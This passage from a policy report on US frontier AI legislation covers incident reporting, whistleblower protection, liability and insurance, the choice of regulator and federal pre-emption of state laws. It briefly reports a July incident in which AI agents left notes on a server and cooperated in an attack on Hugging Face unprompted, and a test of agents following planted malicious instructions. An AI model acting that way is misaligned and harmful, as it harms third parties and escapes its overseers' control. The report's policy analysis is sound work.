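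An earlier warning would have been more useful. OpenAI's staff saw agents leaving notes in May and investigated an alert in June, but neither event clearly meets FRONTIER's definition of a critical incident. Aviation has a system for reporting such near misses. NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and others since 1976, and it publishes many of them with the names removed. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty. AI companies might share more early warnings if offered similar terms, but reporting a serious breach should not spare a company from punishment.

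The bills keep reports much more private. The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt companies' non-public information from federal and state freedom-of-information laws. Under the House's July text of FRONTIER, the Commerce Department would send Congress a yearly summary of anonymised, combined incidents, starting by January 2028. Secrecy encourages companies to be frank and keeps attackers from learning which methods work. But neither bill's reporting rules require a developer to tell the victim. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, which a small business might not be able to do.

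Officials could also receive far more reports than they can investigate. According to LawAI, Axios reported that companies and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face attack alone. A new office would have to rank reports by severity and look for patterns in the less serious ones. The revised FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting further, Lau and colleagues note, so the office would also need more staff.

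### Protection for employees who report a danger

Managers decide whether an event is serious enough to report, and an employee who disagrees may fear losing their job. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect both employees and independent contractors. They could report:

- a security lapse that might let someone steal AI technology;
- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
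- a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security.

The protection covers reports to managers, federal authorities and Congress. A worker whose employer retaliated could complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department had not ruled within 180 days. The remedies include getting the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. Employers could not use a contract to make workers give up these rights or take disputes to private arbitration.

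The clause about danger is the most important part of the bill. Whistleblower laws often protect people who report lawbreaking, but a company can do something very risky with AI without breaking any law. An OpenAI employee who thought in June that the test run should stop would have had trouble naming a law that the run violated. Under the bill, the employee could have pointed to the danger instead, though a judge might not consider a few odd notes on a server a "specific" danger.

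The ban on waivers addresses a problem that has already arisen at OpenAI. Until May 2024, the company asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

But the bill offers no reward. When a tip leads to penalties above $1 million, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays the person who gave it between 10% and 30% of the money collected. A similar payment could matter to AI researchers, who may be giving up a career in a very small industry. It would also encourage weak claims, so Congress would have to limit it to reports that officials confirmed.

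The House bill has been in the Education and Workforce Committee since its introduction without a markup, the session in which a committee amends and votes on a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast. Other proposals also protect whistleblowers. Baker Botts lists such protection among the duties in Anthropic's draft, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* describes a ban on retaliation in the June draft that FRONTIER grew out of. Connecticut has already adopted its own whistleblower protections, as Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

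### Negligence, defects and strict liability

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. The rules differ mainly in what an injured person must prove:

| Rule | What the injured person must prove |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm |
| Liability for a defective product | The model was defective, and the defect caused the harm |
| Strict liability for the activity | The model caused the harm, however careful the developer was |

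Negligence, the usual rule for accidents, is hard to apply to frontier AI because courts have no settled standard of reasonable care and most of the evidence is inside the AI company. Courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, which could exclude much of the damage from a cyberattack.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would treat AI systems as products. Someone claiming a defective design would have to show that a reasonable alternative was feasible, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could all sue. Developers could not use terms of service to make customers waive their rights.

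The Future of Life Institute (2026) has gone further with a model bill for state legislatures. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims could recover damages "without proving negligence, defect, or absence of human control". The institute also offers states a milder product liability bill, under which courts would consider the adequacy of an AI model's controls and testing when deciding whether it was defective.

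According to Hashim and colleagues, SAFE AI would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This fits the July attack better than product liability does, because OpenAI had never sold the research model to anyone. Hugging Face was a third party, and OpenAI did not intend the attack. Hashim and colleagues call the rule ambitious but do not mention whether the victim would have to prove carelessness. The word "unintended" could also cause disputes. If a model robbed a bank on a criminal's instructions, the developer might argue that it was not liable because the user intended the robbery.

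### The economic test of a precaution

In 1947 Judge Learned Hand gave a famous test for negligence in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A person should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is its size. If a precaution only reduces the probability, P is the size of the reduction. Suppose better monitoring costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point. It prevents $5 million of expected harm, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent.

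A court using this test must estimate all three numbers after the event. Under strict liability, it only has to establish the cause and amount of the damage, because a developer that will pay for every accident has its own reason to compare the costs. This is a strong argument for strict liability in AI because developers know much more than judges about which precautions would work.

Strict liability also affects how often a company does something risky. For example, a hacking test might be worth $1 million to its developer but, even with every reasonable precaution, have a 1% chance of causing $200 million of damage to outsiders. A careful developer would run the test under a negligence rule, because it would not have to pay for the damage. Under strict liability, it would pay $2 million on average, so it would cancel the test.

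But if the same test would also produce $3 million of benefits for other people, such as safer software, canceling it would leave society worse off. Developers don't collect all the benefits of AI, so making them pay for all the harm can discourage useful work. This objection is stronger against a rule that covers every harm than against one limited to catastrophes.

### When the harm is larger than the company

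Even strict liability gives too little incentive when a company can't pay. Take a developer worth $100 billion whose model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm:

- Expected harm to society: 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion a year.
- Expected loss to the company's owners: at most 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion a year.

Suppose a precaution costing $3 billion a year would remove the risk. After that cost, society would gain $7 billion a year, but the owners would lose $2 billion, because the most they could lose if the harm occurred is the $100 billion their shares are worth. A higher damages award would not help, since a bankrupt company can't pay it.

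### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear example

Congress could require developers to insure against the harm. In this example, full coverage would cost at least $10 billion a year, which the company would have to pay even in years without an accident. The $3 billion precaution would then save the company money if the insurer could see that it worked and reduced the premium accordingly. Insurers could also inspect the company and refuse coverage if it ignored their advice.

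The US nuclear industry combines mandatory insurance with shared, capped liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. Together the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do about the remaining damage.

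When nuclear operators share the bill for an accident, each has a reason to care about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, though fear of tighter regulation was another motive. AI companies could have the same incentive under a similar arrangement.

The system works best for moderate accidents. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs over Three Mile Island. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of compensation and clean-up after the Fukushima disaster, excluding dismantling the reactors, at about $120 billion, more than seven times what the American system would provide.

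There are more than 90 American reactors but only about five leading AI developers, so an AI pool would have far fewer members. If each of the five promised $10 billion, the pool would cover 5% of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Insurers would also struggle to set premiums, since no AI catastrophe has happened and developers replace their models every few months. If the law required developers to buy cover that nobody sold, it would amount to a ban, and if only two or three insurers sold it, they would in effect be licensing AI.

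Compulsory insurance is still worth having for accidents that cost billions rather than trillions, as long as Congress does not offer a low liability cap in return. In comments on California policy, Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI (2025) call insurance "a complement to, not a replacement for, clear tort liability", meaning the ordinary right to sue for harm. They consider it risky to protect companies from lawsuits while so much about AI is uncertain. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly argues that following federal rules should not by itself give a developer immunity. The government does not yet know what to require of developers, though a developer that is held liable after meeting every requirement may fairly complain.

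### Harm that nobody can undo

Liability can't replace the power to stop a dangerous model before it causes irreversible harm. Damages can't bring back the dead, and nobody could collect them if a disaster destroyed the courts or killed everyone. The threat of a lawsuit deters a company only if it expects the court, the victims and itself to survive.

Weil has proposed a way to make companies pay for part of that risk earlier. When a model causes a small harm through a failure that could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen. Suppose that one such failure in 1,000 would cause $900 billion of harm beyond what the company could pay or insure. Adding $900 million to the damages for each small failure would charge the company for the whole expected loss. The Hugging Face attack could be a test case, since its direct damage was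 modest but it showed that agents could cooperate in an attack without anyone asking them to.

Nobody knows how to estimate the one-in-1,000 figure. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards more than nine times the ordinary damages would satisfy the Constitution. A $900 million penalty for an incident that cost $10 million to repair would be 90 times the damage. Congress would probably have to write the penalty into law, and even then the company would have a serious argument that it was unconstitutional.

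## Which agency would hold these powers

Someone has to read the incident reports, examine the models and sign the halting orders, and the bills before Congress disagree about who. The candidates range from a small testing office to a cabinet department that does not exist yet. A competent authority would need:

- A statute that lets it demand information and stop a model, so that it does not depend on companies' goodwill.
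- Technical staff who can design a test and notice when a company's own test is a poor one.
- Secure access to models, including unreleased ones.
- Enough money for salaries and computing, promised for several years at a time.
- Protection from companies that want leniency, and from politicians who want to reward a friend or punish a critic.

### CAISI and its British counterpart

The executive branch set up CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and Congress has never formally authorised it, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes. A Commerce Secretary can therefore redirect or close it. Howard Lutnick, the current secretary, removed "safety" from its name in 2025. The administration has since renamed it again to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older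 initials are still common. The centre can't order a company to hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements with developers.

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and office space, that would cover 40 people and no computing. Hiring them would also be hard, because ordinary federal pay tops out just below $200,000 and leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much.

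CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent body, NIST, became acting head. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to The Information, cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

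The move could help the centre, since officials close to the president get money and attention more easily. Critics fear that the White House could soften test results to please the industry. CAISI has already stopped publishing its reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Findings were not necessarily suppressed, because the June executive order moved some of the government's testing into a classified scheme. But without the reports, outsiders cannot judge the centre's current work.

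Its earlier work was good. In late 2024 it and the British institute jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results. In September 2025 it published a detailed comparison of American models with those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given.

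The British institute has no statutory powers either. It is part of a government department and relies on companies' cooperation. But Britain's extra money has paid for better testing. The institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and had tested more than 30 models by the end of that year.

A June draft by Trahan and Obernolte would have written CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, FedScoop reports. CAISI's budget would then exceed its British counterpart's if Congress separately voted to spend the money. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 study by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, also called for more money for CAISI and proposed making it the lead agency on AI risks. The draft's guidelines would have been voluntary, and neither they nor a larger budget would give CAISI the power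 to stop a model.

### What the Supreme Court left of agency independence

Congress used to protect regulators from the president by giving power to several commissioners with fixed, overlapping terms. It often limited how many could come from one party, and let the president fire them only for misconduct or neglect. A president who disliked a decision had to wait for the terms to expire to replace the commissioners. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, has five seats with seven-year terms.

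On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court removed most of that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*, voting six to three to overturn a precedent from 1935. Trump had fired the FTC's two Democrats in March 2025 because their service did not fit his priorities, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who can't answer for subordinates he can't remove. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them, so its commissioners use executive power and the president may fire them at will.

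The decision also effectively ends the requirement that the FTC include commissioners from both parties, according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). A president can now fire the other party's commissioners and leave their seats empty.

An effective AI regulator would probably fall under the same rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* lists bringing cases in federal court, issuing binding regulations and deciding claims among the powers that make commissioners removable. Congress could still create an AI commission with seven-year terms, but the president could fire a commissioner for refusing to approve a model built by the president's friend.

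The Federal Reserve is the main exception. The Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whom Trump had tried to fire, keep her job while her case continues. DLA Piper (2026) explains that the majority placed the Fed among bodies that do not exercise executive power. But Congress can't protect an AI regulator by placing it within the Fed. Jones Day (2026) quotes the Court as barring Congress from giving the Fed regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

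Congress may still be able to protect the members of a body that only tests, investigates and publishes from removal, since the Court did not decide how far executive power extends. It is also unclear whether ordinary staff are still protected. The law professor Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal that the Court had made no explicit exception for civil service protections, although other precedents still support them.

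An agency can also have its own source of funding, which protects it from Congress better than from the president. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. In February 2025, Trump's acting director told the Fed that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

There is a democratic argument for the ruling. If a regulator lets a dangerous model through, voters can blame the president, whereas they can't vote out a commissioner. But a president who takes campaign money from AI executives, or feuds with them, now has more influence over their regulator. Congress can still require written reasons for each decision, automatic delivery of test results to its committees, and review by federal judges. Because the president can't fire those judges, Anthropic's proposal to send halting orders through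 a court is more attractive than it would have been before June.

### The candidates compared

| Candidate | Legal power | Technical staff | Access to models | Money | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI or a new Commerce regulator | None to compel now; three bills would add it | Experienced testers, but too few | Voluntary agreements | $10 million a year for CAISI | Weak, since Commerce promotes industry and the White House is closely involved |
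| Homeland Security | Shutdown orders, under the AI Kill Switch Act | Strong on cyber defence, less so on model behaviour | Would need new rules | $2.68 billion proposed for its cyber agency, mostly for other work | Fewer ties to AI companies; little protection from the president |
| NSA | Compulsory review, under the American AI Security Act | Very strong on hacking | Excellent secure facilities | Large, but secret | Fairly safe from companies; hard for the public to check |
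| Energy Department | Compulsory testing, under a 2025 Senate bill | Strong at its national laboratories | Secure sites; the bill would compel access | Large budget, but testing would need its own share | Weak, since it also develops AI |
| Department of AI | Rules, review of plans and approval of releases | None yet | Would come with its powers | Would need new funding | The president could fire its secretary |
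| Charter authority | Charters, testing and shutdown orders | None yet | Government test facilities | Charter fees | Less exposed to budget cuts; more exposed to its largest payers |
| Super Intelligence Force | None from Congress | Borrowed from other agencies | Whatever companies agree to | No figure announced | None from the president |

**The NSA** is the best judge of whether a model can break into a computer network. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both decides which models the June order covers and helps to set the test. Because the agency's work is secret, nobody outside it can tell if the test is wrong.

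The proposal would have federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests. They would report that a model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it or is undetermined, and the director would still decide. The estimated cost is $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. Because these centres depend on government contracts, AI developers have little influence over them, but the Pentagon, which wants to use the models, has a lot.

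**Homeland Security** knows more than the other candidates about the hospitals, water systems and power grids that an emergency shutdown might disrupt. But its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has more pressing needs than AI expertise. MeriTalk reports that Senate appropriators proposed over $60 million to hire for the agency's critical positions, but only a minimum of $5 million for AI-assisted testing of civilian agencies' security. An agency with so little AI work could relay a shutdown order competently, but would need another body's advice on when to issue one. The AI Kill Switch Act therefore requires it to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

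**The Energy Department** has supercomputers, secure sites and scientists who already handle nuclear secrets. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would make developers give it their code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's stated purpose, in the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is to give lawmakers "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for later regulation. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* explains that the department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, which could include licensing or a new agency. Gathering evidence before designing the regulator is sensible, but the department is also building AI through its Genesis Mission, so it would be recommending rules for a technology it develops.

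Sanders and Casar propose a **Department of AI**, which would have a board of scientific and technical advisers and would work with the State Department on an international ban on superintelligence, Roll Call reports. Its secretary would sit in the cabinet, which would help in disputes with other cabinet departments such as Defense and Commerce. The Department of Homeland Security opened quickly in 2003 because it took over 22 existing agencies. There is no similar group of AI agencies to merge, so Congress would have to build the new department almost from nothing.

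**Jayapal's charter authority** would live on the fees that companies pay for their charters, and state attorneys general from both parties would sit on a council to advise it, according to Broadband Breakfast. Fees can make a regulator dependent on the companies it supervises. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated savings banks, got between 12% and 15% of its income from one of them, Washington Mutual. It did little about the bank's risky mortgages before the bank collapsed in 2008, and Congress voted to abolish the office two years later. If five leading developers paid nearly all of an AI authority's fees in equal shares, each would supply close to 20%. Savings banks also had leverage because they could threaten to switch regulators, which AI companies could not do under a single federal authority.

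**The Super Intelligence Force** is better suited to settling disputes between agencies than to regulating companies. Its members can bring together the Pentagon, the FTC and the intelligence agencies. But it exists at the president's discretion, so the next president could disband it on the first day in office.

A new regulator within the Commerce Department, with its own budget and powers set by statute, looks like the best of these options, mainly because CAISI already works with the developers and could supply the first staff. The NSA could keep the classified hacking tests. The regulator would need some distance from the commerce secretary, whose job is to promote American business. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* (2024) describes a bill from Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator from Utah, that would have provided a little of that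 distance by putting an AI safety review office under a Senate-confirmed under secretary. The bill also included a "presumption of approval" for new models, which shows how easily business interests enter a regulator's rules.

### What happened when one agency promoted and regulated

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the bomb programme. In 1954 it also gave the Commission the jobs of encouraging private nuclear power and keeping it safe, which conflicted. Around 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small mock reactor, and most of the water escaped without reaching the core. At hearings the next year, some of the Commission's own experts testified that they doubted its cooling rules, and critics accused managers of playing down such doubts to keep new plants on schedule.

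Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, while the promotional work went to an agency that became part of the Energy Department two years later. This history is a reason to give an AI regulator its own leaders and budget, and a reason not to give these powers to the Energy Department or to a Commerce Department that both promotes and regulates AI.

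Separation did less than its supporters hoped, however. Most of the safety staff moved to the new agency, and the Three Mile Island accident happened four years later. The presidential inquiry found that some of "the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the regulators. The nuclear example also differs from AI because the Commission and its laboratories employed many of the country's best nuclear scientists, while most people who understand frontier models work for AI companies. Even an agency with no duty to promote AI would hire from those companies and lose staff to them.

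### A board that investigates but does not regulate

The National Transportation Safety Board has investigated American plane crashes since 1967. In 1975 Congress took it out of the Transportation Department so that it could criticise the department's regulators. It establishes the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it can't fine an airline or ground a plane. Its reports are not admissible in lawsuits for damages, which makes witnesses more willing to talk.

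An AI board on this model would have been useful in July. Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI, on the company's terms. A board with legal powers could have stayed until it had its answers. Egan and colleagues recommended a mechanism for reviewing incidents and learning from them, but their main recommendations did not specify this model. An AI board's members might also be protected from being fired at will by the president, because investigators exercise little executive power. That protection is uncertain even for the transport board, because it also hears appeals from pilots who lose their licences.

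Regulators can ignore the board's advice for years. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in 1996 and killed 230 people, the board recommended making the vapour in fuel tanks less flammable. The aviation regulator did not issue a rule requiring this until 2008. The rule was still worth having because airliners fly for decades, but an AI model may be out of use before a one- or two-year investigation ends. AI incidents can also be easier to hide than plane crashes, so an AI board would learn of many of them only if a law made companies report them. Such a board would therefore work well only alongside a regulator.

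### Filling the 18 months

If the SAFE AI Act became law on 1 July 2027, most of it would take effect on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before the next president took office and could replace the people administering it. At the recent pace, a developer would release four to six generations of models in those 18 months, or nine to 18 if automation cut the gap between generations to one or two months.

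Those generations could differ a great deal. Egan and colleagues note that GPT-4 could do software tasks that take people about five minutes, while GPT-5, two and a half years later, could do tasks that take them two hours and 17 minutes. At that rate, task length grows about sevenfold in 18 months, and METR's autumn study at Anthropic suggests that progress has since sped up.

Some delay is reasonable because testers still lack good methods. The Institute for Security and Technology describes OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules as a list of obligations that is "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites", and the same is true of SAFE AI. Officials can't write a good standard until someone has worked out how to measure the danger, and they can't enforce a standard until it is written. But work on testing methods should start at once, and several other measures don't depend on it.

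Incident reporting needs little more than a form, a deadline and someone to read the reports. The AI Kill Switch Act would require shutdown rules within 90 days of becoming law, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would start compulsory testing in the same time. An ordinary federal hire takes about 100 days, so both deadlines are ambitious, and the first testers would have to come from CAISI, the NSA and the national laboratories. Without waiting for a regulator to be set up, Congress could also raise CAISI's budget in its next spending bill and require CAISI to publish again. Agencies could also act without a new law by writing contingency plans and rehearsing an AI emergency with the companies, as Egan and colleagues suggest.

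SAFE AI's sponsors could build this into the bill by starting reporting and access after 90 days and leaving only the safety standards for later. They are still taking advice on the text. In the announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, Beyer said they were working "in coordination with committees of jurisdiction", and many committees have jurisdiction.

### Who in Congress would oversee it

Congress has spread its AI bills across at least four House committees, including Homeland Security and Education and Workforce. Each committee sees one part of the problem, and a new regulator could spend much of its time answering to all of them.

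One remedy is a select committee, a temporary panel that a chamber creates for a particular subject. Hakeem Jeffries, the New York Democrat expected to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule one out. Lau and colleagues cite a November Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their jurisdictions. These leaders are defending their influence, but they also have a fair point, because the banking and armed services committees know far more than a new panel would about how banks and armies would use AI. A select committee that dealt only with frontier models would take less of their jurisdiction.

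Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wanted a joint House-Senate committee on AI. He lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer has not taken a position. An earlier joint committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, oversaw nuclear policy from 1946 and, unusually, could send bills to both chambers. Its members became experts, and also some of nuclear power's strongest supporters. Congress stripped it of its powers in 1977. An AI committee could likewise become an advocate for the industry if its members were mainly people who wanted the industry to grow, so the party leaders would need to appoint some sceptics.

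Committees also need technical advice from people who do not work for AI companies. Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding the office in 1995. The office then cost about $22 million a year, more than twice CAISI's present budget. The Government Accountability Office now does some of this work.

In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of respondents called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, which gives members a reason to pay attention. The same month, more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group led by Beyer, his fellow Democrat George Whitesides of California, and Nathaniel Moran, the Republican co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. The caucus plans to help write and advance AI bills,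 and to act as a rapid-response group when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, using members' contacts in industry and intelligence to find out what went wrong.

The caucus could probably move faster than a committee, but House rules give caucuses no budget or staff of their own, and it can't issue subpoenas. In another incident like July's, it could ask the company for its records, but only a committee could make the company hand them over. An earlier House task force on AI, with 24 members, helped produce a package of more than 20 proposals that two of its leaders introduced in April 2026, Broadband Breakfast reports. Congress has not passed the package.

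## State laws and federal pre-emption

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety, but California, New York and Illinois have. If Congress acts, it will have to decide whether to add to those laws or replace them.

### How a federal law overrides a state law

Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. Lawyers call this pre-emption. Congress can write a clause listing what states may not regulate. Even without one, a court can block a state law that conflicts with a federal law, for example because a company can't obey both.

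A pre-emption clause can set a floor or a ceiling. Suppose Congress requires large AI developers to have an independent audit every year, and one state requires an audit every six months. Companies in that state would need two audits a year under a floor but only one under a ceiling, because a ceiling would override the state's stricter rule. Either clause would override a state rule that required an audit only every two years. The federal minimum wage is a floor, which is why many states can have higher ones.

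### What the states require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sets its strictest requirements for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers.

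In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a framework for independent audits of AI systems. In the versions legislators considered in 2025, SB 813 dealt with recognising private verifiers, and AB 1405 with registering auditors and limiting their conflicts of interest. Neither of those versions required frontier developers to be audited.

New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, has similar disclosure rules but a 72-hour deadline for most incident reports. Tam notes that Illinois's SB 315 goes further, requiring annual independent compliance audits from 2028.

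None of these duties has a binding federal equivalent. The six companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, a year before the Illinois audits begin, but that commitment is not legally binding.

### Attempts to override the states

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a tax and spending bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a later attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed.

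Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge these laws. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI rules the administration considers "onerous". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), as saying that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He is right that an executive order can't do this by itself, which is why the order relies on lawsuits and funding restrictions.

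By late November the task force had not won a court ruling that would settle the question. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which covered AI used in important decisions such as hiring, but Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 before any court ruled. According to EPIC, the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

One of the order's legal theories is that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden trade between states. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers must house pigs whose meat is sold in the state, even though nearly all of those farmers were elsewhere. In a policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission has proposed another theory, that its rules implicitly override conflicting state laws, but a policy statement can't bind a court.

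Political pressure has worked faster than litigation. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House used that word to describe a Utah frontier AI bill to the state's Senate majority leader. A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then won 69.5% of the vote in a primary against a sitting state senator, and plans to bring the bill back.

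### From a ceiling to a floor

In June Obernolte and Trahan proposed the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still have regulated how people use AI. *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), from Trahan's office, said the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal versions. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft did not distinguish between federalising a state law and pre-empting it.

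The draft would have left some state duties without a binding replacement. For example, California's SB 942 requires large AI companies to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate, and the draft would have replaced part of that law with voluntary federal standards.

In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Their concern was reasonable because the distinction between developing a model and using it is unclear. If a state banned chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves, a company could argue that complying would require retraining its model, and that the state was therefore regulating development.

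In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its pre-emption of state laws made it harmful on balance.

FRONTIER, which followed in July, was narrower but had no end date. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, says the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "new" makes it unclear whether the bar would apply to SB 53, which was already in force, although the summary names that law as one of its targets. A state power to shut down models, which Newsom wants, is not on the list and might survive.

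Other proposals would also set a federal ceiling. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft by Senate negotiators that would override state AI laws and give AI companies a legal duty of care. The draft that Anthropic circulated in October would override state rules in the same three areas as FRONTIER, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

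Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says the proposal contradicts Anthropic's statement in June that "absent a strong federal law", states should keep full authority. The two conflict only if the proposed law is weak. Bullock called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER with a floor instead of a ceiling. SAFE AI and MONITOR also leave stronger state laws in place. The Illinois audit shows how much the proposals differ:

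| Proposal | What would happen to the Illinois audit |
|---|---|
| June draft | A federal audit every six months would replace it for three years |
| FRONTIER, July text | A yearly federal audit would replace it, with no end date |
| Anthropic's draft | Periodic assessments by federally registered evaluators would replace it |
| FRONTIER as revised, SAFE AI and MONITOR | It would stand wherever it was stricter than the federal rule |

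In the first two cases, companies would still face an audit at least as often as Illinois requires. But Illinois could not require more later, or keep its own audit if federal officials enforced the federal one poorly.

### Why lawmakers changed course

Trahan's reasons for the change are unclear. She had been under pressure since before the June draft came out, as Americans for Responsible Innovation had already run advertisements in Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, objected to the draft's pre-emption, and that the co-chairs of House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

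The November elections explain the change from a ceiling to a floor better than the Hugging Face attack does. OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack two days before FRONTIER's introduction, and Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, cited the incident in support of the bill, which still had a ceiling. Trahan proposed the floor sixteen days after Democrats won both chambers, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues. A Democratic majority in the House makes his support less necessary there, though Trump could still veto the bill.

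Some Democrats opposed replacing state laws from the start, but Ted Lieu said in December 2025 that federal rules could displace them once Congress set a "reasonable standard". By November 2026 he would reject a bill that made the federal standard a ceiling, Broadband Breakfast reports.

### The case for one national rule

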